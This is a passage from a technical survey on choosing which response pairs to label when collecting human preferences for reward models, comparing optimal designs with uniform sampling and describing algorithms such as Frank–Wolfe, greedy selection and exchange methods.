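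Du and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a lower worst-case loss over all θ in a small neighbourhood, to leading order in n, and construct an estimator that attains this limit. Their theorem covers human labels combined with labels from a language model, and their design adjusts for that model's bias. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for DPO, both proportional to a similar trace divided by n. Their trace uses V instead of H, so the constants must account for the outcome variances. Even when all pairs are near-ties, their lower bound is only about a quarter of the large-sample loss.

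The matrix G depends on a model the developers have not yet trained. Han and colleagues compute it from the original model instead, and prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if training changes the parameters only slightly. A larger change can make the weights badly wrong. For example, suppose the original model gives a response a probability of 1%, the only alternative has a reward 6 lower, and β is 1. The ideal trained model gives that response a probability of 80%, so the true weight on this prompt is 16 times the weight computed from the original model.

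### Correct order or low regret

Near-ties take many labels to resolve, though getting one wrong does little harm. The table assumes that annotators label one pair repeatedly until the standard error of its logit is half the logit. The last two columns show the weight of a squared error in that logit in the policy-weighted criterion, if the original model assigns both responses equal probability.

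| Logit | Labels to settle the sign | Reward lost by choosing the worse response | Policy weight, β = 1 | Policy weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

A developer who only wants to choose good responses would not pay for 160,000 labels to avoid a loss of 0.01. An exact tie would make ρ* infinite, so Zhao and Jun have to assume that the pool contains none.

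Other theory also shows that low regret is easier to achieve than a correct choice on every prompt. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the regret is at most of order e^(1/(3−2α)) and the probability of missing the best response is at most of order e^(α/(3−2α)). Here e is the mean squared error of the fitted reward, and α runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when near-ties are rarer. Both bounds shrink in proportion to e when α is 1, but when α is 0 the regret bound shrinks like the cube root of e and the other bound doesn't shrink at all.

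Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, target regret directly. They collect comparisons between language models to learn which model should answer each prompt, and they choose which models to compare based on the uncertainty about them. Their method's average regret over prompts shrinks at the best possible worst-case rate. This result requires a reward estimate that converges fast enough, but the reward need not be linear. The impossibility result of Scheid and colleagues does not apply because it requires an adversary, whereas prompts arrive at random in this setting.

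Zhao and Jun object that regret, as used in earlier work on active learning, measures only the loss on the worst prompt and ignores the order of all responses below the best. A reward model that correctly ranks the best of three responses first has zero regret even if it confuses the second with the third, yet a reward model should capture the relative quality of all three.

The second objection is correct for a developer who picks the single highest-scoring response. It applies less to the policy-weighted criterion, which includes every response that the trained model might produce. Ranking the responses correctly is also not enough for training, because the sizes of the reward differences matter. Suppose β is 1, the original model considers three responses equally likely, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Estimates of 2, 0.1 and 0 rank the responses correctly but lead to a loss of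 0.052 on the training objective. If the true rewards are instead 2, 0.05 and 0, and the estimates are 2, −0.05 and 0, the last two responses are in the wrong order, but the loss is only 0.0005.

Zhao and Jun are nonetheless right that near-ties deserve attention. With β = 0.1, the policy weight on a logit of 0.01 is thousands of times the weight on a logit of 1, because a small reward difference can then shift the trained model substantially. But the policy weight never exceeds 1/(4β), whereas Zhao and Jun's criterion weights each comparison by one over the squared logit, which grows without limit as the logit approaches zero. Their criterion suits developers who will use the ranking itself, for example to filter a dataset. For training a language model, the policy-weighted criterion is better if developers can roughly predict which responses the trained model will give. Zhao and Jun also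 call for a design objective that targets the overall goal of RLHF more directly.

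## How much a design can gain over uniform sampling

Computing a design is worthwhile only if uniform sampling does noticeably worse, whichever errors developers want to reduce. Developers can calculate the difference for any given pool of comparisons before buying labels, but they cannot infer it from convergence rates.

### The gain ratio

By the averaging identity, the prediction variances under uniform sampling average d over the pool. A G-optimal design brings the largest of them down to d. The *gain ratio* of a pool is therefore

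g = (largest prediction variance under uniform sampling) / d.

If uniform sampling uses n labels, the optimal design reaches the same worst-pair precision with n/g labels. In the earlier pool of three pairs, g is 1.5. This ratio is calculated without the outcome variances and applies when the labels follow the design's weights exactly.

Numerical analysts use the same quantity under another name. If the feature differences are the rows of an N-by-d matrix Z, the *leverage score* of a pair is zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z, and the *coherence* of Z is the largest leverage score. Under uniform sampling V is ZᵀZ/N, so a pair's prediction variance is N times its leverage score and

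g = N × coherence / d.

*Quadrature Sampling of Parametric Models with Bi-fidelity Boosting* (2022) notes that coherence always lies between d/N and 1. The gain ratio g therefore lies between 1 and N/d. When g is 1, all pairs have the same variance and uniform sampling is already optimal. When g is N/d, some pair is the only one in the pool that covers a particular direction. For a pool of 100,000 pairs with 100 features, g could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000.

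*Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports that picking rows at random from a large matrix often works, but loses critical rows in many natural cases. Uniform sampling can leave only a small share of the pairs in the pool with very high variance. The variances average d, so at most a tenth of the pairs can have a variance of 10d or more, and at most one in 500 can have a variance of 500d or more.

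### One rare pair

Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which uniform sampling does badly. All but one of the questions share the same pair of feature vectors for their two answers, and the remaining question has a different vector for its first answer. In a pool of 1,000 pairs, 999 therefore have the same feature difference and one has a different one. We can write the two differences as (1, 0) and (0, 1) because invertible changes of coordinates leave prediction variances unchanged.

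Uniform sampling gives the rare pair one label in a thousand, while the optimal design gives it half of all labels. A third design minimises the average variance over the pool rather than the largest variance.

| Design | Share of labels on the rare pair | Variance, common pairs | Variance, rare pair | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.1% | 1.001/n | 1,000/n | 2/n |
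| Best for the worst pair | 50% | 2/n | 2/n | 2/n |
| Best for the average | 3.1% | 1.03/n | 33/n | 1.06/n |

The gain ratio is 500, the highest possible for a pool of this size with two features. But the optimal design lowers the variance of only one rare pair, while doubling the variance of the other 999 and leaving the average no better. Whether the gain is worth having depends on what the rare pair tests. If it is the only pair that tests whether a response gives dangerous medical advice, developers may accept a less precise reward elsewhere.

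The third design is an attractive compromise because it cuts the variance of the rare pair by a factor of 31 and raises that of the common pairs by only 3%. A cruder option that works for any pool is to split the budget equally between uniform sampling and the G-optimal design. The combined design matrix is then at least half the matrix of either design alone, so no pair's variance is more than twice what either design would give with the full budget.

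The 500-fold saving also requires annotators to label the same pair many times. If they label each pair only once, a design can cover both directions with two labels, while uniform sampling without repeats needs about 500 on average to reach the rare pair. But the rare pair's logit is then estimated from a single answer, and no design can make that estimate more precise.

### Features that are spread evenly

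Suppose instead that a pool holds 22,500 pairs with 100 features, and that each coordinate of each feature difference is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The design matrix under uniform sampling is then close to the identity, so a pair's prediction variance is roughly the squared length of its feature difference. This squared length has a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14.

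A standard tail bound states that such a variable exceeds

d + 2√(dx) + 2x

with probability at most e⁻ˣ. Setting x to log N, which is about 10, gives 183. We therefore expect at most one pair in the pool to exceed 183, so the gain ratio is unlikely to be much above 1.8. A more accurate approximation puts the largest variance near 165 and the gain ratio at about 1.65. With the same budget, the optimal design would lower the worst standard error by only 22%.

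Dividing the bound by d gives 1 + 2√(log N/d) + 2 log N/d, so the limit on the gain shrinks as the number of features grows. For the same number of pairs, the limit is about 1.2 with 1,000 features and about 5 with 10. A larger pool raises it very little. With 100 features, even ten million pairs would raise the limit only to about 2.1.

The gain ratio leaves out a further disadvantage of uniform sampling at small budgets. By chance, a random sample of n pairs covers some directions better than others. If the d features are normally distributed, this multiplies the expected variance of the estimated reward difference for an unlabelled pair by n/(n − d − 1). With 100 features, this factor is 1.11 at 1,000 labels and 2.0 at 200. A design can correct some of this imbalance, so it may help more with a few hundred labels than the gain ratio suggests.

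Allowing only one label per pair limits how much the design can gain. The 1,000 longest differences in this pool have an average squared length of about 132, compared with 100 for the whole pool, so no choice of 1,000 different pairs can lower the average variance by more than a factor of about 1.5 relative to a random sample, even after allowing for the sample's chance imbalance.

Mukherjee and colleagues include uniform sampling among their baselines and note that it is known to be competitive on real problems, where the features may cover the space almost evenly.

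### What makes a pool uneven

Features from a neural network may vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. This alone does not show that the weak directions are rare or that a design must gain a great deal over uniform sampling. *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (Drineas, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2011) defines leverage scores from the left singular vectors of the matrix alone. The scores therefore do not depend on the singular values, which measure how much the features vary in each direction.

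A decaying spectrum of V indicates a large gain only if the weak directions are weak because few pairs contain them. In the rare-pair pool, V under uniform sampling is diagonal with entries 0.999 and 0.001. A second pool, in which every feature difference is (±0.9995, ±0.0316) with all sign combinations equally common, has the same V. But each of its pairs has a prediction variance of 2, so the gain ratio is 1. Every pair in this pool carries a little information about the weak direction, and no selection can do better than uniform sampling.

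The spectrum matters once the fit includes a penalty on the size of θ. Suppose the variances in 100 directions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. With n = 1,000 labels, outcome noise of variance 1 and a penalty equivalent to a standard normal prior, the average posterior variance is about 40/n, compared with 100/n without the penalty. The prior largely determines the estimates in the lowest-variance directions, but a design computed from V without the penalty would allocate labels to those directions as if they mattered as much as the others.

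*Duplicated prompts* can create rare directions. When one group of pairs makes up a share p of the pool and is the only group that covers k of the features, uniform sampling gives its members an average variance of k/p. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 pairs are copies of 100 template questions that vary in only 10 of 100 features, while the other 1,000 pairs cover the remaining 90. If each group covers its own features evenly, the variance in the smaller group is 900 and the gain ratio is 9. Removing the copies leaves 1,100 pairs and lowers the gain ratio to 1.1, so in this pool, deduplication followed by uniform sampling does almost as well as the optimal design.

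*Unequal lengths* can let a design reduce the variance of every pair. Suppose the feature differences point evenly in all directions, and 1% of them are three times as long as the rest. The mean squared length is 1.08 times that of the short ones, so the gain ratio is 9/1.08, or 8.3. Labelling only the long pairs reduces the variance of every pair by this factor, including the short ones. This improves average accuracy, but it relies on two assumptions.

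The first assumption is that long pairs have outcomes as uncertain as short ones. If a short pair has a logit of 2, a pair three times as long in the same direction gives only about a fifth as much information, whereas the assumption implies 9 times as much.

The second is that the reward is exactly linear. Sabato and Munos (2014), in *Active Regression by Stratification*, drop this assumption for labels that are noisy numbers. Their method oversamples some points and then reweights the labels, so that the fit still approaches the best linear predictor for the original pool. Let ψ² be a point's prediction variance under uniform sampling multiplied by the mean squared error of the best linear predictor there. The largest possible saving is then

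(average of ψ²) / (average of ψ)².

If that error is the same everywhere, the saving for the pool with 1% long pairs is a factor of 1.04 instead of 8.3, so almost all of the gain came from assuming that a measurement on long pairs also applies to short ones. The ratio equals 1 when all points have the same ψ and has no upper limit in general. It affects only the constant, not the rate at which the error shrinks.

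### Average error with many rare directions

The rare-pair pool had only two features, so it may understate what a design can do for average error. Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, study the average directly. They measure how far the fitted model's expected log-likelihood on the pool falls short of the true model's. For a large budget this loss is proportional to

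trace(H(π, θ)⁻¹ H_pool) / n,

where H_pool is the information matrix under uniform sampling. Uniform sampling makes the trace equal to d, with the outcome variances included.

In one example, one direction accounts for nearly the whole pool, and each of the other d − 1 directions appears with probability 1/d². A design that gives about half the labels to the common direction and divides the rest among the rare ones lowers the trace from d to less than 4 for any number of features. With 100 features, the average falls from 100/n to 3.9/n, a 25-fold reduction. The gain ratio for the worst pair is 100.

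The 99 rare directions make up only 1% of this pool but contribute 99% of the average variance under uniform sampling. The design doubles the variance for the common pairs, which make up the other 99% of the pool, from 1/n to 2/n. A developer who tests the reward model on a random sample of pairs and counts how often it picks the right response could easily see no improvement, because accuracy depends little on how wrong the few bad predictions are.

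The saving in average variance cannot exceed the gain ratio. In coordinates where V under uniform sampling is the identity, the longest feature difference has squared length gd. The trace of any design's V is therefore at most gd, so the trace of its inverse, which is the average variance, is at least d/g. The pool with unequal lengths reaches this limit. A gain ratio close to 1 therefore rules out a large saving on either measure, at least in the unweighted approximation.

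Chaudhuri and colleagues also show how to obtain the saving without knowing θ. They use a first random batch to estimate θ roughly, then use that estimate to compute the design for the second and last batch. They prove that the resulting error matches the best achievable error up to lower-order terms. As a precaution, they draw a fraction m^(-1/6) of the second batch uniformly, where m is the batch's size. For 1,000 labels, that is nearly a third. Their theorem allows repeated labels on the same item, and they leave the case without repeats open.

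### A prompt that uniform sampling misses

The variances above are averages over many possible samples, but with a small budget, uniform sampling may never draw the pair that matters. Das and colleagues prove that this can keep the loss in reward on the worst prompt above a constant with high probability. They describe their theorem as the first provable negative result for RLHF with randomly chosen prompts.

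Their construction has N prompts with two responses each. All but one prompt have the feature difference (1, 0), and the last has (−1/2, √3/2). The true θ points halfway between these two vectors, so the first response is better by the same amount on every prompt.

1. With probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, none of the n labels falls on the last prompt.
2. They set the reward difference to log(N − 1), so an annotator prefers the worse response with probability only 1/N. With probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, all n labels on the common prompts are then correct.
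3. If both events occur, the maximum-likelihood estimate with the same length as θ points along (1, 0).
4. This estimate is right about every common prompt. On the last prompt it gives a negative logit, so the developer chooses the worse response and loses log(N − 1).

Both events occur together with probability at least 1 − 2n/N. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uniform sampling therefore loses 6.9 on the last prompt at least 90% of the time.

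The argument does not need the reward difference to grow with the number of prompts, an assumption that makes the example look artificial. Suppose instead that the difference is 1 on every prompt, so annotators are right 73% of the time, and that the fit includes a small penalty on the size of θ. Without a label on the last prompt, the fitted θ still lies along the first feature, and it gives the last prompt the wrong sign whenever it is right about the others. With 50 uniformly sampled labels, this happens about 95% of the time. The Gaussian approximation suggests that getting the last prompt right with 95% probability takes about 14 labels on it. A design that puts half its labels on that prompt needs 28 in total, while uniform sampling needs about 14,000, the same 500-fold ratio as before.

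The loss under uniform sampling can be called constant only while the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts, N. Das and colleagues call the problem trivial once the budget exceeds N, because developers could then label every prompt. The published version of their paper states this condition in the theorem itself. For a fixed pool, the loss eventually shrinks to zero. If developers sample with replacement, the chance of having missed the last prompt is about 37% after N labels and 5% after 3N.

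The gain also depends on how loss is measured. In the original example, a loss of 6.9 on one of the 1,000 prompts averages to about 0.007 per prompt. The theorem is a good reason to avoid uniform sampling if a single failure would be serious, but it has little relevance for a developer who wants good responses on average to prompts like those in the pool.

### Smaller bounds and smaller errors

Das and colleagues compare this failure with the guarantee for their method, APO, whose loss is at most of order d√(κ/n), ignoring logarithms. But κ is very large in their example, about a million for 1,000 prompts, because the fitted logits can be twice the true ones. Even without its constants and logarithms, the bound drops below 6.9 only after more than 80,000 labels, while the proof that uniform sampling fails applies only with far fewer than 1,000. The two theorems together therefore don't prove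 that APO does better on this example at any budget, although a direct calculation leaves little doubt that labelling the rare prompt more often helps.

A comparison of upper bounds can also suggest a gain that does not exist. Mukherjee and colleagues say that uniform sampling cannot attain their rate of d²/n, because their proof would give it a rate of dL/n for L questions. That rate comes from bounding the variance with the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix. In the rare-pair pool, this correctly gives a largest variance of 1,000/n. In the pool where every difference is (±0.9995, ±0.0316), the smallest eigenvalue is the same, so the bound is again 1,000/n, but the true largest variance is 2/n. Comparing the bounds would suggest a 500-fold saving where none is possible. In simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues, the measured savings over the best competing method ranged from 1.7-fold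 to 3.3-fold.

In control problems, an agent has to learn how its environment works as well as what people want. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, REGIME, first explores the environment without human input and learns to predict the results of actions. It then picks pairs of policies by applying the greedy rule based on V to their expected features, and runs each pair once. People compare the recorded runs only after these steps.

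For a loss of at most ε, they prove that the number of human labels needs to be no more than order κ²d²/ε², ignoring logarithms and factors for the length of a run and the size of the features and weights. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which asks for a label on every pair of runs, has a bound of order

(|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε²,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The total number of runs has the same bound for both algorithms, so the saving is in human labels only.

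The size of the reduction in labels depends on which term in the bound dominates. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and logits of up to 4, the bound on labels is about 300 times smaller than the earlier algorithm's. With logits of up to 10, the difference is only 0.2%. These figures compare proven bounds, and a better analysis of the earlier algorithm might close some of the gap. The reason for the reduction is still sound, since learning how an environment behaves doesn't require human labels. This helps less with language models, where the next state is just the text so far plus one more token, so there is nothing to learn about the transitions.

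The published version of APO cites a bound of the same order, κ²d²/ε², for Zhan and colleagues and describes its own result as tighter in κ. Solving APO's bound for the number of labels gives κd²/ε², which is smaller by a factor of κ. That factor, too, is a ratio between two proven bounds. The settings also differ, since APO chooses among given prompts and responses, whereas Zhan and colleagues choose policies in an environment they first have to explore. Both methods pick pairs by nearly the same measure of uncertainty.

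## Computing a design over a large pool of candidate pairs

A design saves labels only if developers can compute it, and the number of candidate pairs grows quickly. Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts at a time, with 10 responses to each. Each prompt gives 45 pairs, for a total of 22,500. If annotators may also compare responses to different prompts, the total rises to about 25 million, counting each pair in both orders. Only about 12.5 million of these are distinct, since z and −z give the same information.

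The number of ways to choose 500 of the 22,500 pairs has 1,040 digits, so nobody can try them all, but finding the best weights is a convex problem. The algorithms below use V. To use H with an estimated θ instead, developers first multiply each z by √(p(1 − p)).

### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published their algorithm for quadratic programming in 1956. For a D-optimal design, it repeatedly moves weight to a single pair:

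1. Start from a design whose V has an inverse.
2. Compute the prediction variance zᵀV⁻¹z of every pair in the pool, and call the largest one g.
3. Stop if g is close to d.
4. Otherwise multiply all weights by 1 − γ, add γ to the weight of the pair with the largest variance, and return to step 2.

The best step size has a closed form:

γ = (g/d − 1)/(g − 1).

To derive it, note that the step multiplies the determinant of V by (1 − γ)^(d−1) · (1 + γ(g − 1)). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

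(d − 1)/(1 − γ) = (g − 1)/(1 + γ(g − 1)),

and solving for γ gives the formula. (Here g is the variance itself. The gain ratio of the previous section is g/d for uniform weights.)

In the pool of 999 identical pairs and one rare pair, uniform weights give the rare pair a variance of 1,000. With d = 2, the step size is 499/999. The rare pair's weight rises from 0.001 to exactly 0.5, every variance becomes 2, and the algorithm stops after one step.

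The algorithm takes longer on the earlier pool of three pairs. Starting from equal weights, it moves weight to pair 3, then to pair 1, and keeps alternating between them. The largest variance is within 10% of d after 10 steps and within 1% after 100. The delay comes from pair 2, which should have no weight but still has 1% after 65 steps, because each step shrinks its weight without removing it. Variants that can also take weight away from a pair avoid this problem. Here, dropping pair 2 and rescaling the other weights reaches the optimum at once.

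The stopping rule limits how many labels a better design could save. If the largest variance is g, the optimal design needs at least a fraction d/g of the labels to reach the same ellipsoid volume, and exactly that fraction to reach the same worst-pair variance. A design with g = 1.05d therefore wastes at most 5% of its labels. Scheid and colleagues accept a much rougher solution, with g up to 1.5d.

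### The cost of a step

Computing all the variances from scratch takes about Nd² multiplications. For 22,500 pairs and 64 features, the width of the last layer in the reward models of Shen and colleagues, that is 92 million. Inverting V takes about d³ more, but only the first step needs a full inversion. Later steps change V by a single zzᵀ, so the new inverse is

[V⁻¹ − γV⁻¹zzᵀV⁻¹/(1 − γ + γg)] / (1 − γ).

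The variances can be updated in the same way. If vᵢ is the old variance of pair i and cᵢ = zᵢᵀV⁻¹z, its new variance is

[vᵢ − γcᵢ²/(1 − γ + γg)] / (1 − γ).

This takes about Nd multiplications, or 1.4 million in the example. Small numerical errors build up over many updates, so it is sensible to recompute the inverse occasionally.

When the pool includes comparisons across prompts, the program can reduce computation further. Each cᵢ is the difference between two numbers, one for each response, so the program computes one number for each of the 5,000 responses and then subtracts them in pairs. Each of the 12.5 million distinct pairs then needs only a few simple operations per step.

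General-purpose software is slower. Mukherjee and colleagues used CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation. It took 4.7 seconds to compute a design for 100 lists of responses and 50 seconds for 800, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lists. At that rate, 22,500 lists would take about 23 minutes, which is still short compared with the time annotators need.

### Where to start, and how many pairs remain

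Uniform weights are a safe starting point if the pool spans all the features. In a pool with a gain ratio of 1.65, they are already within a factor of 1.65 of the optimum. However, all 22,500 pairs start with some weight, and the ones the optimal design doesn't use lose it slowly, as pair 2 did.

Starting from one pair keeps the design small, because each step adds at most one new pair, so after 100 steps the design contains at most 101. But V has no inverse at the start, so the program has to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it, and this multiple shrinks along with the old weights at every step. A compromise is to start with d pairs that span the feature space, each with weight 1/d.

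For 64 features, the earlier limit means that an optimal design needs at most 2,080 pairs. The algorithm may return a design with more pairs, because several designs can have the same V.

### Rounding to whole labels

Scheid and colleagues round up each pair's share of the labels, which preserves the precision of the ideal design but can exceed the budget. With 64 features, rounding up could add 2,080 labels, more than four times a budget of 500.

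To stay within a budget of n labels, developers can distribute only n − s labels according to the weights, where s is the number of pairs in the design, and then round each pair's count up to a whole number. The total is at most n, and the result is at least as precise as the ideal design with n − s labels. For 55 pairs and 1,000 labels, the loss of precision is at most 5.5%. For 2,080 pairs and 500 labels, this method doesn't work because there are more pairs than labels, so developers must leave most of the pairs out. They could draw 500 pairs at random with the weights as probabilities, but this brings back some of the chance imbalance of uniform sampling.

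### One label per pair

If annotators label each pair at most once, no weight can exceed 1/n. Frank–Wolfe can handle this limit if each step moves the design towards one that gives equal weight to the n pairs with the largest variances, rather than towards a single pair. The closed-form step no longer applies, so the program searches for the best step size numerically.

Du and colleagues use this approach with their policy-weighted criterion. They compute the capped weights, keep the pairs with the largest ones, and swap pairs in and out as long as this improves the criterion. They allow at most one pair from each group of related texts. Their experiments use an archive of 49,635 comparisons, so the method works at a realistic scale.

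*Greedy selection* skips the weights and adds one pair at a time by the determinant rule given earlier. It never revisits a choice, so its list can be suboptimal. Suppose we can collect two labels and the pool contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). The greedy rule first takes (0.8, 0.8), the longest difference, and then one of the others, which gives a determinant of 0.64. The best list is (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a determinant of 1. The greedy list is therefore as informative as the best list would be with 80% as many labels.

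In general, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the log-determinant, because a label adds less when more labels have already been collected. This percentage applies to a logarithm, so the shortfall in information can be much larger. If the best list multiplies the information in every direction by 100, greedy selection is guaranteed to multiply it by only about 18 on average across directions, and it could need more than five times as many labels to match the best list.

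An *exchange method* starts from any list and looks for a swap that raises the determinant. Let S be the sum of zzᵀ over the list, and write sᵢⱼ for zᵢᵀS⁻¹zⱼ. Replacing pair i with pair j multiplies the determinant by

(1 − sᵢᵢ)(1 + sⱼⱼ) + sᵢⱼ².

In the example, replacing (0.8, 0.8) with the missing pair multiplies the determinant by 1.56 and produces the best list. With 500 pairs chosen from 22,500, there are 11 million possible swaps, which a computer can check in seconds. The method stops when no single swap increases the determinant, although changing two pairs at once still might.

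A simple calculation limits how far any list can be from the best one. The values of zᵀS⁻¹z for the pairs on the list add up to d. Dividing the sum of the n largest values in the whole pool by d gives the limit. If the result is 1.2, the best list of n distinct pairs is worth at most 1.2 times as many labels as the current list. The limit can be too pessimistic, since it is 1.14 for the best list in the example, where the true ratio is 1, but it is usually more informative than the 63% guarantee.

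### Shortcuts for larger pools

The easiest shortcut is to search only a random part of the pool. Shen and colleagues give every selection method the same 20,000 random candidates. That is most of the pool when both responses in a pair must share a prompt, but less than 0.2% of the distinct pairs across prompts. Sampling loses little if the features are spread evenly, because the largest variance grows very slowly with the size of the pool. But if only one pair covers a direction, a small sample will almost certainly miss that pair, and no selection method can then cover the direction.

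They also replace the search for the best subset with a *first-order approximation*. They give every candidate a weight of 1, compute how fast the determinant of the information matrix would change with each weight, and take the candidates with the largest rates. These rates are proportional to

p(1 − p) zᵀS⁻¹z,

where S is now the information matrix of all the candidates together. So the method ranks the pool once by leverage, including the outcome variances, and takes the top of the list.

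The approximation is accurate when few pairs are removed, but this method removes at least 95% of the pool. With 64 features, if the method keeps 500 pairs with twice the average leverage, the formula puts the remaining determinant at about −60 times that of the whole pool, although this determinant cannot be negative. Only the ranking can be useful, and it ignores overlap among the selected pairs. Suppose 300 near-ties have the feature difference (1, 0), another 400 have (0, 1), and the budget is 300 labels. Pairs in the smaller group have higher leverage, so they get all the labels and the second feature gets none.

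Shen and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by drawing pairs at random with probabilities proportional to the rates. In the example, it gives about half of the labels to each group, which is optimal. Their past-aware rule also helps, because it adds the information from earlier labels to S. After a first batch from the smaller group, it would choose the next batch from the other group. This may be one reason they got better reward models with smaller batches.

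The table compares the work for 22,500 pairs, 64 features and 500 labels, using the updates described above.

| Method | Multiplications | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, 100 steps | 0.3 billion | The weights still need rounding |
| Greedy selection | 0.7 billion | Never reconsiders a choice |
| Exchange | 0.7 billion for the first swap, then about 0.02 billion each | Can stop at a list that only a double swap would improve |
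| First-order approximation | 0.2 billion | Ignores overlap among the selected pairs |

An ordinary computer can do a billion multiplications in about a second. At this scale the first-order approximation saves almost no time, so greedy selection followed by exchanges is the better choice.

### Randomized Frank–Wolfe

The pool is much larger when annotators rank several responses instead of comparing two. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) considers questions with 100 possible answers, of which an annotator ranks K. Each question has 4,950 possible sets for K = 2, 161,700 for K = 3 and about 17 trillion for K = 10.

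The DopeWolfe algorithm draws a new random sample of sets at every step and moves weight to the one with the highest score. A set's score is the sum of the prediction variances of its pairs, so the program computes the 4,950 pair variances once per step and adds them up as needed. It stores only the nonzero weights. When K is above 2, the step size has no simple formula, so the program finds the best one by golden-section search, which repeatedly narrows an interval around the maximum.

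For the triples, 1,000 steps took 1,647 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. About 100 steps, or 165 seconds, were usually enough. Each step needs only about 50 million multiplications, so much of the 1.6 seconds per step is probably overhead. Clustering the candidates to get a varied selection can require more computing resources. K-medoids, one such method, failed on a pool of 630,000 pairs because it needed 2 terabytes of memory.

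The proven bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of sets divided by the sample size. For sets of ten with samples of 100,000, this ratio multiplies the bound by about 170 million, yet the algorithm converged in 200 steps on one dataset and 1,500 on another. The bound is loose because the proof includes progress only from steps where the sample contains the best set in the pool, while in practice a good set usually works nearly as well.

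The rare-pair pool is an exception. If each step samples 100 of the 1,000 pairs, nothing changes until the rare pair appears. This takes 10 steps on average, which is exactly the factor in the bound. Sampling the pool only once, at the beginning, would be worse because it would leave out the rare pair 90% of the time. But developers cannot tell from a random sample whether the largest variance in the whole pool is close to d, so a run that has stopped improving may still be missing a rare pair. For ordinary pairs, a full search takes so little computation that developers don't need to take this risk.

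### Batches

Smaller batches require more computation because the developers refit the reward more often, and each refit changes the win probabilities. If they retrain a neural network, its last-layer features also change, so the developers have to recompute every variance.

Shen and colleagues report that retraining their small network on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes. Collecting those labels in batches of 125 would take 80 rounds, or a few hours of computing. The annotators' schedule limits the number of rounds more than computing does. A vendor that delivers once a week for six weeks allows about six rounds, so developers should choose the pairs in each batch carefully instead of relying on the next round to make up for poor choices.

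### Fewer labels than features

With fewer than d labels, the determinant of S is zero for every list, so developers add a multiple λ of the identity matrix to S, as in Bayesian D-optimality. The value of λ then affects which pairs are best. For example, if the pool contains two copies of (3, 0, 0) and one of (0, 1, 0), and the budget is two labels, the best list covers both directions when λ is below 1.125 but contains both copies of (3, 0, 0) when λ is larger. Thekumparampil and colleagues set λ to one millionth, which only keeps the calculation from failing. A larger λ makes sense if it matches the penalty used to fit θ. In both cases, the choice of pairs depends on the units of the features, whereas under the plain D-criterion it does not.

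### Reducing the number of features

Most of the computational requirements above grow with d or d², so developers often shorten the feature vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues represent each question and each answer with a vector of 768 numbers. They multiply both vectors by a random matrix to reduce each to 10 numbers, then use all 100 products of a question number and an answer number as features. Without this reduction, there would be 589,824 features.

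A *random projection* is fast and needs no data, but it discards most of the information. Projecting to 10 dimensions typically changes the squared distance between two answers by about 45%. If the original 768 features vary equally and independently, the 10 projected features explain on average only 1.3% of the variance in a reward that is linear in the original features. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the loss may be smaller.

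*Principal component analysis* keeps the directions in which the responses vary most. Thekumparampil and colleagues used it to reduce 1,024 numbers to 98 on one dataset and 78 on another. This probably discarded little useful information, because the differences among 100 answers span at most 99 dimensions. In a larger pool, it could remove a direction that varies little but matters a lot, such as accuracy when responses differ mostly in length.

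Developers can choose pairs using the short vectors and still train the reward model on the full ones. The design then doesn't guarantee precision in the directions the short vectors leave out, but the labels may still contain information about those directions.

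## Simulations in which the linear model is true

Simulations measure a design's gain without buying any labels. Researchers choose a true θ and sample the answer to each question from the probabilities that the linear model assigns. They then fit a reward to the answers and compare it with the true one. The features, the link from rewards to choices and the independence of the labels are all exactly as the design assumes, so these are probably the most favorable conditions for a design.

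### Four tests with simulated annotators

Mukherjee and colleagues ran four tests of Dope, their design for lists of answers, and averaged each over 100 runs. They measured the ranking loss per question, which is the average number of answer pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. They compared Dope with four other methods: uniform sampling, a design that represents each list by the average of its answers' features, a method that groups the lists into clusters and draws from the cluster centres, and APO. They tuned the number of clusters and kept the best result, which favours the clustering method.

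The simplest test has 400 questions with four answers each. Every question and answer is a random vector of six numbers, scaled to length 1. Multiplying each number in the question vector by each number in the answer vector gives the 36 features. Each coordinate of θ is a random number between 0 and 1. The simulated annotators give every answer in a list a noisy score. Dope's loss fell fastest, but the losses of uniform sampling, APO and the averaging design fell almost as fast.

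Another test keeps this setup but replaces the scores with rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists. The annotator picks an answer as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the best of the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Dope needed 60 rankings to match the lowest loss that the next-best methods, again including uniform sampling, reached with 100.

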